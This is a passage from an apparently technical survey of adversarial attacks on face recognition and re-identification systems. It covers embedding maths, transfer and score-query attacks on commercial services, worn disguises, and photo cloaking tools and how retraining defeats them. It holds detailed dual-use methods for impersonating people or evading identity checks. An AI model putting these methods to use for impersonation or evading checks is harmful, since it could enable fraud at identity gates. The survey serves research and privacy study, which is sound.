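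Converting the scores in the border example to angles shows that evasion needs a smaller change than impersonation. The traveller's score of 0.42 means that the live and passport embeddings are 65 degrees apart, and the threshold of 0.35 corresponds to 69.5 degrees. To evade a match, the traveller therefore has to turn the live embedding just over 4 degrees directly away from the passport embedding. A stranger with a score of 0.05 starts 87 degrees away and has to move almost 18 degrees closer to match.

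The direction in which the embedding moves matters even more than the distance. If the perturbation pushes the embedding at right angles to both its starting point and the stored embedding, a turn of φ degrees multiplies the score by cos φ. A turn of 34 degrees is still enough for the traveller to evade the match, but the stranger's score only shrinks from 0.05 towards zero, however long the push. In a space of 512 dimensions, nearly all directions are useless to the impersonator in this way. If the operator has set the threshold for one false match per million, the region that the impersonator must reach contains about one stranger's face in a million, while the evader can land almost anywhere else.

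Published success rates depend heavily on the threshold. *DiffAttack* (2026), an evasion method tested on unseen networks and the commercial service Face++, set the threshold for each of its open networks so that one stranger in a hundred would be accepted. A border gate would use a much stricter threshold. Some researchers use no threshold and instead train the recogniser to choose from a fixed list of names. Evasion then succeeds if the recogniser picks any wrong name, and impersonation succeeds if it picks the name the attacker chose.

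### Attacking through substitute networks

A perturbation computed on a single substitute network may not transfer to the target, so a common method is to use several substitutes and optimise their average:

L = (1/M) Σ s( fₘ(x + δ), fₘ(t) )

where f₁ to f_M are the substitutes. A change that exploits an oddity of one network improves only one term of the sum, so the optimisation favours changes that work on all of them. *Adv-TGD* (2026), an impersonation method, takes gradients from three substitutes and tests the result on a fourth network. Its baseline is worth noting. Completely unaltered photos already passed as the target in 4.31% of cases on average, and in 13.6% for one small network, MobileFace, on one dataset. Any impersonation rate from a test like this includes some matches that needed no attack.

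Attacks probably transfer between models because good recognisers arrange faces in similar ways. *Breaking High Confidence* (Kim, Paik and colleagues, 2026) builds on the finding that two faces tend to be about as similar in one network as in another, even when the networks differ in design and training data.

*StyleAT* (2026) measures transfer by dividing an attack's success rate on each unseen network by its success rate on the substitute network it was built for, then averaging the ratios. An attack that succeeds on 90% of faces against the substitute and 45% against each unseen network scores 0.5. Extra rounds of optimisation against the substitute did not lower the score, which suggests that they did not make the attack more specific to that network.

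The ratio can mislead when the unseen network is weaker. In *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems*, Kaznacheev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025) built a grey patch for the forehead using scores from ArcFace. On edited photos from Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), the patch defeated ArcFace in 80.7% of comparisons and FaceNet, which the attack had never used, in 86.4%, giving a ratio above 1. But an unoptimised strip of somebody else's forehead, pasted on instead, still defeated FaceNet in 68.2% of comparisons and ArcFace in only 5.7%. Most of the apparent transfer came from FaceNet's difficulty with any unfamiliar forehead.

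### Asking the target for scores

Many commercial services return a similarity score for every comparison, which an attacker can use to improve an image step by step. The method in *Inverting Black-Box Face Recognition Systems via Zero-Order Optimization in Eigenface Space* (2025) rebuilds a recognisable face from scores alone but needs about 40,000 queries per image. Other methods of this kind have used between 4,000 and 300,000. Kaznacheev and colleagues cite a limit of 20 requests a minute on the free tier of Microsoft's face service, at which 40,000 queries would take about 33 hours.

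Kim and colleagues need 100, which would take five minutes. They send a fixed set of face photos and compare each with the victim's enrolled face. If xᵢ is the embedding of the i-th photo and *y* is the victim's unknown embedding, each score is roughly

sᵢ ≈ xᵢ · y

The attacker doesn't know the target's embeddings, but a substitute's values for xᵢ are good enough because different networks lay out their embeddings similarly. Each score then gives the victim's position along one direction. A hundred scores can't determine all 512 numbers in the victim's embedding, so the attacker uses the best fit, which a second network turns back into a picture of a face.

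An earlier version of this attack failed at strict thresholds. Its reconstructed faces had an average similarity of 0.33 to the real ones, and only about 0.2% of them passed at a threshold of one false match per million. Three sources of error explain this. If the substitute model had matched the target perfectly, the average similarity would have been 0.46. Adding a perfect image-generating network would have raised it to 0.53, and adding the best possible choice of directions would have raised it to 0.64, enough for more than 97% to pass. The new attack reduces all three errors.

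The new attack succeeded for 92.8% of the LFW identities against Amazon Rekognition at a confidence threshold of 99, the setting Amazon recommends for police use. A year earlier, *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation* (2025) had reached at most 13.70% at the same setting. Against open-source recognisers set to allow one false match per million, the new attack's success rate ranged from 32.63% to 89.27%. A strict threshold alone therefore gives little protection against an attacker who can obtain scores.

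The attack has two requirements that many systems don't meet. The service must return a numerical score against the victim's face, not just a yes or no. It should also accept uploaded images, because the attack produces a new picture of a face rather than a small change to the attacker's own. A person standing at a gate would need some way to present that picture to the camera.

### Vision-language models as face checkers

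General-purpose chatbots that accept images can also compare faces, although they weren't trained to produce face embeddings with a calibrated threshold. *Towards Zero-Shot Differential Morphing Attack Detection with Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) asked GPT-4o and Google's Gemini whether two photos showed the same person. Some pairs were genuine, and in others one photo was a morph, a blend of two people's faces that either of them might use as an identity photo.

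The scores for morphs overlapped with those for genuine pairs, more so with Gemini than with GPT-4o, and the type of morph made a large difference. The paper concludes that the risk of accepting morphs as genuine is considerable. Both models have since had successors. The experiment shows a weakness in these models as face checkers, but because a morph is not a perturbation calculated against the model being tested, it does not measure how they would respond to the gradient attacks described above.

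### Glasses, hats and stickers

*Face De-Identification* (Wei, Yu and Zhao, 2026) traces attacks on face recognisers that use worn items back to 2016, when Sharif and colleagues printed optimised textures on eyeglass frames, both to evade recognition and to impersonate other people. Sharif's team later trained a generator to make the frames look more like real designs.

Those frames did badly against newer recognisers. In *Robust Attacks on Deep Learning Face Recognition in the Physical World*, Shen, Yu and colleagues (2020) rebuilt the later version and tested it with ten student volunteers. On edited photos, impersonation succeeded in 14.83% of tests against ArcFace, 70.83% against CosFace and 25.67% against FaceNet. When the volunteers wore printed frames and looked straight at the camera, all three impersonation rates fell to zero, though evasion still worked in 50% to 62.5% of cases.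 Shen and colleagues blame the small area of the frames and the large datasets used to train the newer recognisers.

AdvHat, which Komkov and Petiushko published in 2019, is a rectangular printed sticker for the front of a hat, designed to stop the ArcFace model from recognising the wearer. FaceAdv, a method from Shen and colleagues, trains a generator to produce three small stickers that go directly on the face, in areas such as the brow, the bridge of the nose and the fold beside the mouth. During training, the method uses a 3D model of the volunteer's head to fit the stickers to the curves of the skin and match the lighting.

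Sticker size has a large effect. In a test on edited photos, making every side of each sticker a quarter longer raised the success rate of impersonation against ArcFace from 17% to 57%. But a sticker on the nose cannot be made much larger without covering the eyes.

The ten volunteers then wore the printed stickers 50 cm from a webcam, and the team filmed each attack for 20 seconds. The attack had full access to the recognisers, which classified each face as one of 153 people. Evasion succeeded in 75% of cases against ArcFace and in all cases against CosFace and FaceNet. The table gives the impersonation rates, which depended strongly on how the wearer held their head.

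| Target | Edited photos | Worn, facing forward | Head turned 20° one way | Head turned 20° the other way | Head raised 20° | Head lowered 20° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace | 63.17% | 4.17% | 29.17% | 0% | 12.50% | 8.33% |
| CosFace | 88.67% | 29.17% | 33.33% | 16.70% | 41.67% | 25.00% |
| FaceNet | 94.50% | 54.17% | 29.17% | 16.67% | 16.67% | 45.83% |

The ArcFace stickers sat mostly on one side of the face. Turning that side towards the camera gave the best result, 29.17%, and turning it away gave zero. Geometry accounts for much of this. If a sticker lies on a part of the cheek that faces 45 degrees to the side, the camera sees it at 71% of its full area when the wearer looks straight ahead. Turning the sticker 20 degrees towards the camera increases this to 91%, while the same turn away reduces it to 42%, and the nose may hide part of what is left. Evasion against ArcFace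 also dropped with distance, from 75% at 50 cm to 37.5% at 70 cm.

These percentages probably rest on fewer cases than the stated method implies. Shen and colleagues define success as a share of video frames, with about 110 frames for each attack. But almost every impersonation figure for the worn stickers is a multiple of 1/24, and almost every evasion figure is a multiple of 1/8, which suggests that the team counted people and targets rather than frames. If so, 29.17% means seven successes out of 24, and 4.17% means one out of 24.

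FaceAdv needs the target's gradients, while the forehead patch of Kaznacheev and colleagues needs only scores from a substitute model, and every wearer can use the same pattern. Ten people wore a printed copy and walked towards a camera for 60 seconds, moving their heads by up to 15 degrees. ArcFace misidentified them in 63% to 72% of frames and FaceNet in 92% to 99%. The results include outdoor daylight, although the paper lists indoor-only testing as a limitation. The paper also reports no filmed test with a blank patch, so the FaceNet figure may again be largely due to the covered forehead.

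### Masks, printed faces and projected light

Face masks, which became common during the pandemic, offered room for a larger pattern. In 2022, Zolfi and colleagues printed a single universal perturbation on fabric masks. Kaznacheev and colleagues report that it lowered ArcFace's average similarity by 0.554 on one dataset and cut recognition on closed-circuit video to 3.34%. That drop in similarity would take a typical genuine match well below most thresholds. Because any mask hides the mouth and chin, isolating the effect of the print requires a comparison with a plain mask.

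Another weakness of flat patterns is that many systems run an anti-spoofing check to confirm that the camera is looking at a live, solid face. AT3D, a 2023 method, produces a textured piece of artificial face that the attacker 3D-prints and wears. It optimises the short list of coefficients that a standard face model uses to describe shape and texture, rather than adjusting every point of the surface separately. This makes the search faster and keeps the result close to a plausible face, which also helps it transfer. According to Wei and colleagues, the printed pieces got past four commercial anti-spoofing services, two phone systems and two access-control systems.

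Attackers can also use light, which leaves nothing on the skin. One 2019 attack rapidly alternated two projected images, the perturbation and a second image that cancels it. Above about 25 changes a second, the human eye blends the two, but a camera with a short exposure can record one without the other. Other researchers tried infrared lamps in a cap, whose light people cannot see, but the cheap infrared filter in most ordinary cameras blocks it. ALPA (2020) used an ordinary camera and projector, and calibrated the position and colour of the pattern on the wearer's face. ProjAttacker (2025) added models of how skin reflects light and how the camera processes the picture. All the projector methods must keep the beam on the face, which is much easier when the person stands still.

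### Face paint

The best-known anti-recognition make-up, CV Dazzle, is older than all of these attacks. The artist Adam Harvey introduced it in 2010 as a set of bold face-paint designs and hairstyles meant to stop software from finding a face at all. The usual detector at the time, the Haar cascade, slides a window over the picture and compares the brightness of neighbouring rectangles. It checks, for instance, that the eyes are darker than the cheeks and that the bridge of the nose is lighter than the eyes. The checks run in stages, and the detector discards the window as soon as one stage fails. Dark paint on the cheeks or hair across the nose could reverse enough of these contrasts to make the detector miss the face.

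Kilany and Mahfouz describe Haar cascades as still popular, but neural detectors such as MTCNN and RetinaFace now lead the benchmarks. These learn from large numbers of faces in poor light, at odd angles and partly covered, rather than depending on a short list of contrasts that someone can look up and reverse. CV Dazzle also wasn't designed to alter the embedding, so once a newer detector finds the painted face, the recogniser works with whatever the paint leaves visible.

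*Adversarial Camouflage* (Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues, 2026) instead uses paint to target the recogniser. Its patterns are stripes or chevrons defined by a width, an angle and a few colours. A program overlays a pattern on photos and adjusts only these values, following the gradient of the average similarity between embeddings. The result is much cruder than a pixel pattern, but a person can paint it by hand in five to ten minutes, and the same design is meant for every face.

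Before painting anyone, the team used GPT-5.2 to draw the patterns onto photos more realistically, and tested ten recognisers on the results. Then they painted 20 people of varied ethnic backgrounds and took 1,120 photos in even light, in five poses and at two distances. The table gives the average share of same-person pairs that the ten recognisers still matched.

| Pattern | Computer-generated images | Painted faces |
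|---|---|---|
| None | – | 99.5% |
| Random | 88.0% | 94.9% |
| Optimised stripes, restricted colours | 69.3% | 82.8% |
| Optimised chevrons, any colour | 26.2% | 80.2% |

The chevrons appeared highly effective on a screen but caused only about one miss in five on skin. Their large advantage over the stripes also shrank to under three percentage points. The random pattern had about a quarter of the chevrons' effect on real faces, so any pattern would have produced that much. Because a face must be detected before it can be matched, the random pattern's small effect also suggests that bold paint now does little to hinder detectors.

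The chevrons affected some networks much more than others. The two versions of FaceNet matched only 55.3% and 48.7% of pairs, but the largest conventional network still matched 95.0% and three newer transformer networks matched 90.7% to 94.4%. Several participants said that the paint stopped Face ID from unlocking their phones, though Borsukiewicz and colleagues did not test Face ID systematically. They suspect that it uses a stricter threshold, which fits their finding that the paint lowered most scores without always pushing them below the cutoff.

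### Seven disguises on people who walk

In *Design-driven Deception of Face Recognition*, Petrelli, Dulake and colleagues (2026) started with designers' ideas instead of gradients. In a two-hour workshop, six product designers came up with 120 ideas for avoiding being recognised by a camera. The team combined similar ideas into 50 concepts, mocked up most of them, and tested the mock-ups on themselves in 2021 using DeepFace, an open-source package that shares its name with the 2014 network. Nineteen concepts worked with every camera and model they tried.

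All of the successful attacks covered the eyes and the bridge of the nose. Masks and false noses that left this area visible failed, as did most of the make-up. A projection of somebody else's face and a mask printed with a false nose and mouth also failed, although earlier papers had reported success with projected faces and masks. Petrelli and colleagues infer that the earlier attacks worked because of the calculated pattern, not the object that carried it.

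They turned the best ideas into seven wearable disguises: three thin patterned snoods worn over the face, a pair of dusty safety goggles, glasses that shine light outwards, and two hats that cast light on the face. They made some compromises for comfort and safety, such as replacing the ultraviolet lamps that had worked well in the laboratory with weaker visible light.

Fourteen people wore the disguises while walking through a hall with a camera high in one corner, along a corridor with spotlights, and up to a camera at face height, as at a passport gate. The team recorded them, then ran two frames per second through open-source software. They avoided commercial services to protect the participants' data, so the results provide little direct evidence about deployed systems.

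At the gate, both models identified everyone without a disguise. In the hall and corridor, one model never exceeded 70% accuracy, even on bare faces. The other exceeded 70% only for bare faces, one of the hats with its light off and, in the corridor, the snood patterned with lines. A high camera angle and uneven light reduced accuracy as much as many of the disguises did. Petrelli and colleagues argue that tests on digitally perturbed photos miss the complexity of live recognition. Their results are good evidence that conditions matter, but they did not test anyone wearing a calculated pattern in the corridor, so they did not measure how much of its effect such a pattern would lose there.

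The larger trial used only the gate, where recognition is easiest. It had 39 participants (22 white, nine Indian and eight Nigerian) and 54 combinations of detector, recogniser and distance measure. In 2024 the team ran the same videos through newer recognisers, then added 3,000 LFW faces to a gallery that had held only the 39 participants. The table shows how often the software correctly named the white participants, the largest group.

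| Disguise | 2023, best combination | 2024, best combination | 2024, one combination, 39 faces | Same, 3,000 faces added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% | 95% |
| Snood with lines | 18% | 76% | 62% | 20% |
| Snood with blobs | 33% | 90% | 71% | 30% |
| Snood with crosses | 48% | 95% | 95% | 68% |
| Goggles | 40% | 68% | 50% | 24% |
| Hat with white light on | 55% | 45% | 32% | 24% |
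| Glasses with light on | 59% | 73% | 55% | 57% |

After a year of progress, the snoods appear almost useless in the first two columns, but the last two show that much of this result depended on the tiny gallery. The visible part of a covered face may be enough to pick one person out of 39, but with 3,000 more faces to choose from, somebody else's is often a closer match. The larger gallery hardly affected the recognition of bare faces. An evasion rate measured on a few dozen people can therefore badly understate how well the same disguise would work in a police search.

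Petrelli and colleagues also conclude that the white light made black participants easier to recognise, but their figures show that it lowered recognition in both groups, though less for black participants. In the 2023 trial, the best combinations recognised 88% of the Nigerian participants with the hat's light off and 75% with it on, a difference of one person. For white participants, the light lowered the rate from 82% to 55%.

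The disguises also increased false matches to other people in the gallery. The software misidentified white participants as one Indian participant 55 times in the undisguised videos and about 950 times in the disguised ones. Because there were ten disguised conditions and only one undisguised, the rate per condition rose by about 70%.

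## Altering photos before posting them to defeat scraped face databases

Cloaking a photo means making small changes to it before posting it. If a company copies a user's cloaked photos into a face database, and somebody searches that database with an ordinary picture of the user, such as a frame from a street camera, the search should fail. Glasses, stickers and face paint work only while people wear them, but cloaking is meant to protect people who are wearing nothing unusual. The obvious target is Clearview AI, which built a face search tool for police and had collected more than 3 billion photos from the web by 2020.

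Cloaking therefore alters the stored reference photos (the gallery) but not the photo being identified (the probe), while a disguise does the reverse. Researchers class cloaking as poisoning because the user corrupts the data before anyone builds a recogniser from it.

### Fawkes and LowKey

The program that made cloaking popular is Fawkes, from the University of Chicago. Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2020), in *Fawkes*, describe how it first picks a target person. It draws random people from a public dataset, averages the embeddings of each one's photos, and chooses the person whose average is furthest from the user's own photos. It then pairs each of the user's photos *x* with a photo *t* of the target and solves

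minimise ‖f(x + δ) − f(t)‖ + λ · max(|δ| − ρ, 0)

The first term pulls the altered photo's embedding towards the target's. In the second term, |δ| measures how different the two versions look to a person, and ρ is the most difference allowed. The penalty is zero up to that limit and grows beyond it. Using a target makes Fawkes's search faster than pushing the embedding as far from the original as possible, and it avoids extreme embeddings that a database owner could easily spot.

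The target doesn't have to be in the database for cloaking to work. Suppose a street picture of a woman scores 0.6 against her unaltered photos and 0.25 against the most similar stranger. If cloaking lowers the score against her photos to 0.1, the search returns the stranger. Cloaking works better when the database contains more strangers. In one of the team's tests, protection rose from 68% when the recogniser could identify only two people to more than 99% when it could identify more than six.

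Shan and colleagues found the changes barely visible at Fawkes's standard setting. In *This tool could protect your photos from facial recognition*, the journalist Hill (2020) reported that the most extreme setting made her look ghoulish and seemed to give her three-year-old daughter facial hair. Fawkes shifts a photo towards the least similar face in its dataset, which usually belongs to someone of the opposite sex, so the cloak tends to add a hint of moustache or eye make-up.

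Fawkes was designed for a company that trains its recogniser on the user's photos. Cherepanova, Goldblum and colleagues (2021), in *LowKey*, objected that the best systems instead use a network that has already finished training, and simply store an embedding of each new photo. Their own program, LowKey, has no target person. It pushes the stored embedding away from the original in any direction, on several networks at once:

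maximise (1/2n) Σ [ ‖fᵢ(x) − fᵢ(x′)‖² + ‖fᵢ(x) − fᵢ(G(x′))‖² ] / ‖fᵢ(x)‖ − α · P(x, x′)

Here x′ is the altered photo, f₁ to fₙ are four networks (two designs, each trained in two ways), and *P* measures visible difference. Each network's calculation includes face detection and alignment, so the cloak has to still work after those steps. *G* blurs the altered photo slightly. Without the blurred term, a database owner could remove most of the protection by blurring every photo before computing its embedding.

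The two teams tested their programs on the same commercial services and got very different results for Fawkes. Shan and colleagues uploaded 50 cloaked photos of one co-author and searched with 32 uncloaked ones. Cloaks computed on a normal network worked every time against Microsoft Azure Face, 34% of the time against Amazon Rekognition and never against Face++. Cloaks computed on an adversarially trained network worked every time against all three.

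Cherepanova and colleagues cloaked the gallery photos of 100 of the 530 people in FaceScrub, a celebrity dataset. For Amazon's service, they added a large set of other faces to the gallery. The table shows how often each service found the right person.

| Photos in the gallery | Rekognition, first result | Rekognition, first 50 results | Azure, first result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 93.7% | 95.4% | 90.5% |
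| Cloaked with Fawkes | 77.5% | 94.9% | 74.2% |
| Cloaked with LowKey | 0.6% | 2.4% | 0.1% |

Part of the disagreement over Fawkes may come from how the teams counted success. Rekognition reports a match only when the score is above a threshold, so a cloak succeeded in the Chicago test if it pushed the score below that threshold. The LowKey test had no threshold, and a cloak had to make the user's photos rank behind other people's. A police search in which an officer reads through a list of candidates is closer to the LowKey test, where Fawkes made almost no difference. The Chicago test also used just one person's face.

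### The user moves first

LowKey's numbers look decisive, but they describe the services as they were when the team ran the test. Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, argue that no cloak can keep such a result, because of the order in which the two sides act:

1. The user alters a photo with whatever tool exists at the time, and posts it.
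2. The trainer, meaning whoever builds the recogniser, copies the photo along with the user's name.
3. The trainer chooses a network, at any later date, and applies it to every photo collected so far.
4. A camera takes an ordinary picture of the user, and the trainer searches for it.

The user cannot change a photo once it has been scraped. For lasting protection, the cloak has to work against every network the trainer might adopt for as long as the user's face stays recognisable. Posting new photos with a better cloak later doesn't help, because the trainer can ignore them and keep using the old ones.

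With worn patterns, the operator installs a network first, and the wearer can then study it and design a pattern against it. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues accept that this order favours the wearer, so their argument doesn't apply to the glasses and stickers described earlier. Their argument also assumes that the trainer knows which photos belong to which person, which is usually true of photos from a social media profile.

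### Retraining, or just waiting

One experiment tested cloaking, which means altering photos before posting them, on the FaceScrub dataset of celebrity photos. In each trial, one celebrity played the user, and all of that person's photos available to the trainer were cloaked. The recogniser gave each test picture the name attached to the nearest stored embedding. With an ordinary network called WebFace, the error rate averaged over 20 celebrities was 8% without cloaks and between 55% and 77% with LowKey or one of two versions of Fawkes.

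Someone training a facial recognition model can download or query cloaking programs like anyone else, and adapt the model to them. Researchers ran the programs on photos of 265 celebrities other than the users being protected, then trained the WebFace model further to recognise the clean and cloaked versions of each photo as the same person. Afterwards the error rate for cloaked users was no higher than for anyone else. This is easier than ordinary adversarial training, in which the attacker can keep adjusting the perturbation to the improved network, because the perturbation in a posted photo is already fixed.

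The team also trained a detector of cloaked images on photos of 25 people. In a test on 20 other people, it caught 99.8% of the images that had been cloaked by LowKey or by Fawkes at its strongest setting, and 99.8% of the images it flagged were cloaked. Someone training a facial recognition model could use such a detector to discard cloaked photos and keep any clean ones. Police could also use it to single out people trying to hide.

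A cloak with secret randomness for each user might stop the trainer from learning its pattern, but Radiya-Dixit and colleagues knew of no program that achieved this. Softpedia's *What's new in Fawkes 1.0* (2023) lists a random choice of network among the changes, but the retrained recogniser still resisted that version.

An oblivious trainer knows nothing about cloaking and switches to better networks as they appear. The original Fawkes, version 0.3, substantially raised the error rate only on the network its developers had used to compute the cloaks. Version 1.0 raised the error rate to 100% on its own network and fooled several other established ones, but failed against a newer recogniser called MagFace. LowKey fooled MagFace but failed against a version of CLIP, OpenAI's general image network, that had been adapted to faces. That version misidentified 16% of pictures for LowKey users,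 compared with about 8% for people in general.

The cloaks failed on networks unlike those their developers had used, but not all of these networks were newer than the cloaks. MagFace came out in March 2021, a month before Fawkes 1.0, and OpenAI released CLIP in the same month as LowKey. The results are therefore weaker evidence about the effect of waiting for newer networks than they first seem. A separate experiment on photographs of objects is a better test of time. The team computed perturbations against four networks available in 2015 and tried them on later ones. The perturbations reduced the accuracy of a network from December 2015 from 76% to 8%, but had much less effect on one from October 2020, whose accuracy fell from 83% to 57%.

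A trainer might hesitate to adopt a network that resists cloaks if it recognises people who don't use them slightly less well. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues addressed this by running MagFace first and using the more resistant network only when MagFace's best match was weak. Fewer than 2% of ordinary pictures needed the second network, and overall accuracy was at least as good as MagFace's.

Something similar happened outside the laboratory in 2021, when Microsoft's Azure suddenly began recognising people from some images cloaked with Fawkes. Emily Wenger, one of the tool's creators, described the change in MIT Technology Review's *How to stop AI from recognizing your face in selfies* and said she did not know why it had happened. BGR's *This Free App Protects Your Photos From Facial Recognition* (2026) attributes it to adversarial training against Fawkes, but Microsoft might equally have changed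 its network for other reasons. The team released an update that worked against Azure again, and Wenger called the contest a cat-and-mouse arms race.

The update protected only photos that people cloaked afterwards. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues tested a user who switched versions partway through, with half of the photos cloaked by version 0.3 and half by version 1.0. A network that version 1.0 had fooled every time now made errors on only 6% of pictures. A search can succeed with a single usable photo, and many of the photos with the older cloak were still usable.

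Fawkes had more than 840,000 downloads by May 2022, when it was last updated, according to BGR. It was still available in early 2026. BGR suggests checking a cloak by asking a chatbot whether the original and cloaked photos show the same person. This is a poor check, because the chatbot's answer is little evidence of whether the cloak works against a face search company's current network, and no evidence of whether it will work against a later one.

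### Newer cloaks

The best reply to Radiya-Dixit and colleagues would be a cloak that still works after the trainer has adapted. Newer methods are certainly stronger against fixed networks. Yahn, Ilhan and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Face Privacy Protection From a Single Image*, present FaceCloak, which computes one mask per person instead of a new perturbation for every photo. The user supplies a single photo, and an image generator produces eight synthetic pictures of the same face with other expressions, poses and lighting. FaceCloak then looks for one mask δ that works on all of them:

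minimise (1/8) Σ [ ‖f(Sᵢ + δ) − f(far)‖ − ‖f(Sᵢ + δ) − f(near)‖ ]

S₁ to S₈ are the synthetic pictures, "far" is the face in a reference set least like the user's, and "near" is the one most like it. The mask may change most pixels by up to 8/255, but by up to 32/255 around the eyes, nose and mouth and in finely detailed areas, where noise is harder to see. Applying the finished mask to another photo only requires adding it to that photo.

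Yahn and colleagues compared FaceCloak with 29 other methods, using ten recognition networks. On a dataset of 500 ordinary people, FaceCloak prevented a correct first result in 85% to 88% of searches on average, depending on the network used to compute the mask. The best earlier method in each comparison reached 77% to 82%. On a celebrity dataset, FaceCloak reached about 81%. The figures for the other methods come from earlier papers, and the comparison doesn't include Fawkes or LowKey.

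None of this tests the argument about the order of moves. The team checked that the mask survived blurring, added noise, JPEG compression and changes of brightness and contrast, but did not retrain any recogniser on masked photos. The newest of the ten network designs dates from 2021 at the latest, about five years before FaceCloak, so the tests don't show how the mask would do against a network released five years after it. FaceCloak's code is public, which would let a trainer produce pairs of clean and masked photos as Radiya-Dixit and colleagues did. Using one mask for everything may add another weakness, because somebody with both the clean and masked versions of a single photo could probably estimate the mask and subtract it from the rest.

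The FaceCloak experiments also used the masked photo as the probe and kept clean photos in the gallery. This matches a stranger trying to identify the person in a posted selfie, whereas Fawkes and LowKey were built for a street picture searched against posted photos. A later version of *Ulixes* (2020), another cloaking proposal, cites the failure of Fawkes and LowKey as a reason to develop cloaks that do not rely on poisoning. But a selfie used as a probe cannot be changed after posting either, and a stranger can save it and search again in five years with a better network.

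*How to stop AI from recognizing your face in selfies* also describes a different kind of poisoning, tried by Daniel Ma of Deakin University and colleagues. Their "unlearnable examples" are photos with small changes that make a network learn nothing from them during training. The researchers argue that a trainer cannot adapt to this by collecting more examples. However, a company that only stores embeddings from a finished network doesn't train on the user's photos, so the changes would have no training to disrupt.

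Shan and colleagues, who developed Fawkes, wrote that a later workaround could expose photos that people had already cloaked. According to the University of Chicago's computer science department, the team expected developers to adapt but hoped cloaking would make face recognition without consent harder and more expensive. Experiments by Radiya-Dixit and colleagues suggest that the extra expense is small, since retraining took 500 steps on photos of 265 people.

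### Differences by race and gender

Even while a cloak works, it may not work equally well for everyone. Merino and King, in *Who Wore It Best?*, ran Fawkes on more than 127,000 US mugshot-style photos of black and white men and women. They compared each cloaked photo with unaltered photos of the same person, using ArcFace and a commercial recogniser, and measured how far the similarity scores fell. Their main measure, d-prime, is usually defined as

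d′ = |μ₀ − μ₁| / √[ (σ₀² + σ₁²) / 2 ]

where μ₀ and μ₁ are the average scores before and after cloaking, and σ₀ and σ₁ are their standard deviations. A d′ of 1 means that the average moved by about one standard deviation. They also reported the earth mover's distance, which here is roughly the average fall in the score. The table gives the results at the strongest setting.

| Group | d′, ArcFace | Average fall, ArcFace | d′, commercial | Average fall, commercial |
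|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black men | 3.13 | 0.31 | 0.83 | 0.13 |
| Black women | 2.82 | 0.29 | 0.67 | 0.11 |
| White men | 2.78 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 0.09 |
| White women | 2.10 | 0.27 | 0.60 | 0.09 |

Black men gained the most protection on both recognisers at every setting. Whether white men or white women gained more depends on the measure. Merino and King also divided the protection by the visible damage to the photo, and found that black people as a group got more protection for the same amount of damage.

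Results differ more between recognisers than between groups. The commercial system's d′ values are between a fifth and a third of ArcFace's. Merino and King probably used Fawkes 1.0, which computes its cloaks on ArcFace models. If so, the ArcFace column overstates how well the cloak works against other recognisers.

A larger fall in the score does not necessarily mean that more people escape recognition, because groups can start from different average scores and the study did not report how many comparisons dropped below a threshold. The study also used cloaked photos as probes, not as gallery images. Cloaking was designed to prevent correct matches, not the false matches to other people's photos that have led to wrongful arrests.

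### Photos already online

Most people who start cloaking already have unaltered photos on the web, and friends, employers and newspapers may add more. In the street-camera example, a single unaltered photo that scores 0.6 puts the woman back at the top of the list, however many cloaked photos are stored with it. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues found that one unaltered photo among a user's cloaked ones was enough to defeat the cloaking programs they tested.

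Fawkes does a little better against a recogniser trained on all of the user's photos, because the cloaked ones still influence what it learns, but protection fell below 39% once more than 15% of the photos were clean. Shan and colleagues propose a second account under another name, filled with pictures of someone else or of a computer-generated face, altered so that their embeddings resemble those of the user's clean photos. The recogniser then associates two names with the same region of the embedding space. With the second account, protection stayed above 87% as long as fewer than 31% of the user's photos were clean, but that test assumed the user knew which network the trainer used. Protection was 65% when the team prepared the second account for four possible networks at once.

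A trainer can also avoid cloaks by using only photos from before mid-2020, when Fawkes came out. Adult faces change slowly enough that photos taken at 20 can identify someone at 30. Clearview's chief executive, Hoan Ton-That, told Hill in 2020 that billions of unmodified photos were already online and that it was almost certainly too late for a tool like Fawkes. He also said that Fawkes had not interfered with his system when he tried it, and that cloaked images could help to improve it. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but the later experiments support both claims.

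Cloaking is therefore most useful to people with few earlier photos, such as young children, whose faces will also change more. Ben Zhao, who leads the Fawkes project with his students, suggested to Hill that a platform like Facebook could cloak every photo it displays. That would cover old posts as well as new ones and spare users the work, but it would not affect the copies that Clearview and others had already made.

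## Attacks on the distances used in person and vehicle re-identification

Re-ID software usually searches for a person or vehicle that was not in its training data. Market-1501, one of two standard datasets for person re-ID, contains pictures of 1,501 pedestrians from six cameras. Developers train on 750 of these people and test on the other 751. *Cross Domain Knowledge Learning with Dual-branch Adversarial Network for Vehicle Re-identification* (2019) describes the same kind of split for VeRi-776, with 576 vehicles for training and 200 others for testing.

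Ordinary attacks on image classifiers are hard to reuse against re-ID models because they work by making a wrong label score highest, and a re-ID search produces no labels. Many re-ID networks are trained by identifying the people in the training set, but developers then discard the part that outputs identities and keep only the embedding. The attacker therefore has to change the distances between embeddings, which is why researchers call this a metric attack.

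Bai, Li and colleagues (2019) compared classification and metric attacks on a ResNet-50, a widely used image network, in *Adversarial Metric Attack and Defense for Person Re-identification*. The network's mAP on Market-1501 was 77.52% on unaltered pictures. A classification attack on the gallery images lowered it to 52.93%, while a metric attack with a budget of 5/255 lowered it to 0.37%.

The classification attack has so little effect because a photo's embedding can cross a class boundary without moving far. Suppose two photos of a woman have embeddings 0.3 apart, and the nearest photo of anyone else is 1.0 away. Moving one of her embeddings by 0.1 might carry it across the boundary between two people in the training set, so that the discarded classifier would have labeled the photo as someone else. But her two photos are still at most 0.4 apart, so a search with one returns the other first.

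### Five images in a new order

Suppose a system searches a gallery of five images for a white van. Images A and B show the right van, and C, D and E show three other vans. The attacker alters the probe image to evade a match, which changes its distance to every gallery image. The distances in this example are invented.

| Gallery image | Distance before | Rank before | Distance after | Rank after |
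|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (right van) | 0.3 | 1 | 1.1 | 5 |
| B (right van) | 0.4 | 2 | 1.0 | 4 |
| C | 0.7 | 3 | 0.6 | 1 |
| D | 0.8 | 4 | 0.7 | 2 |
| E | 0.9 | 5 | 0.8 | 3 |

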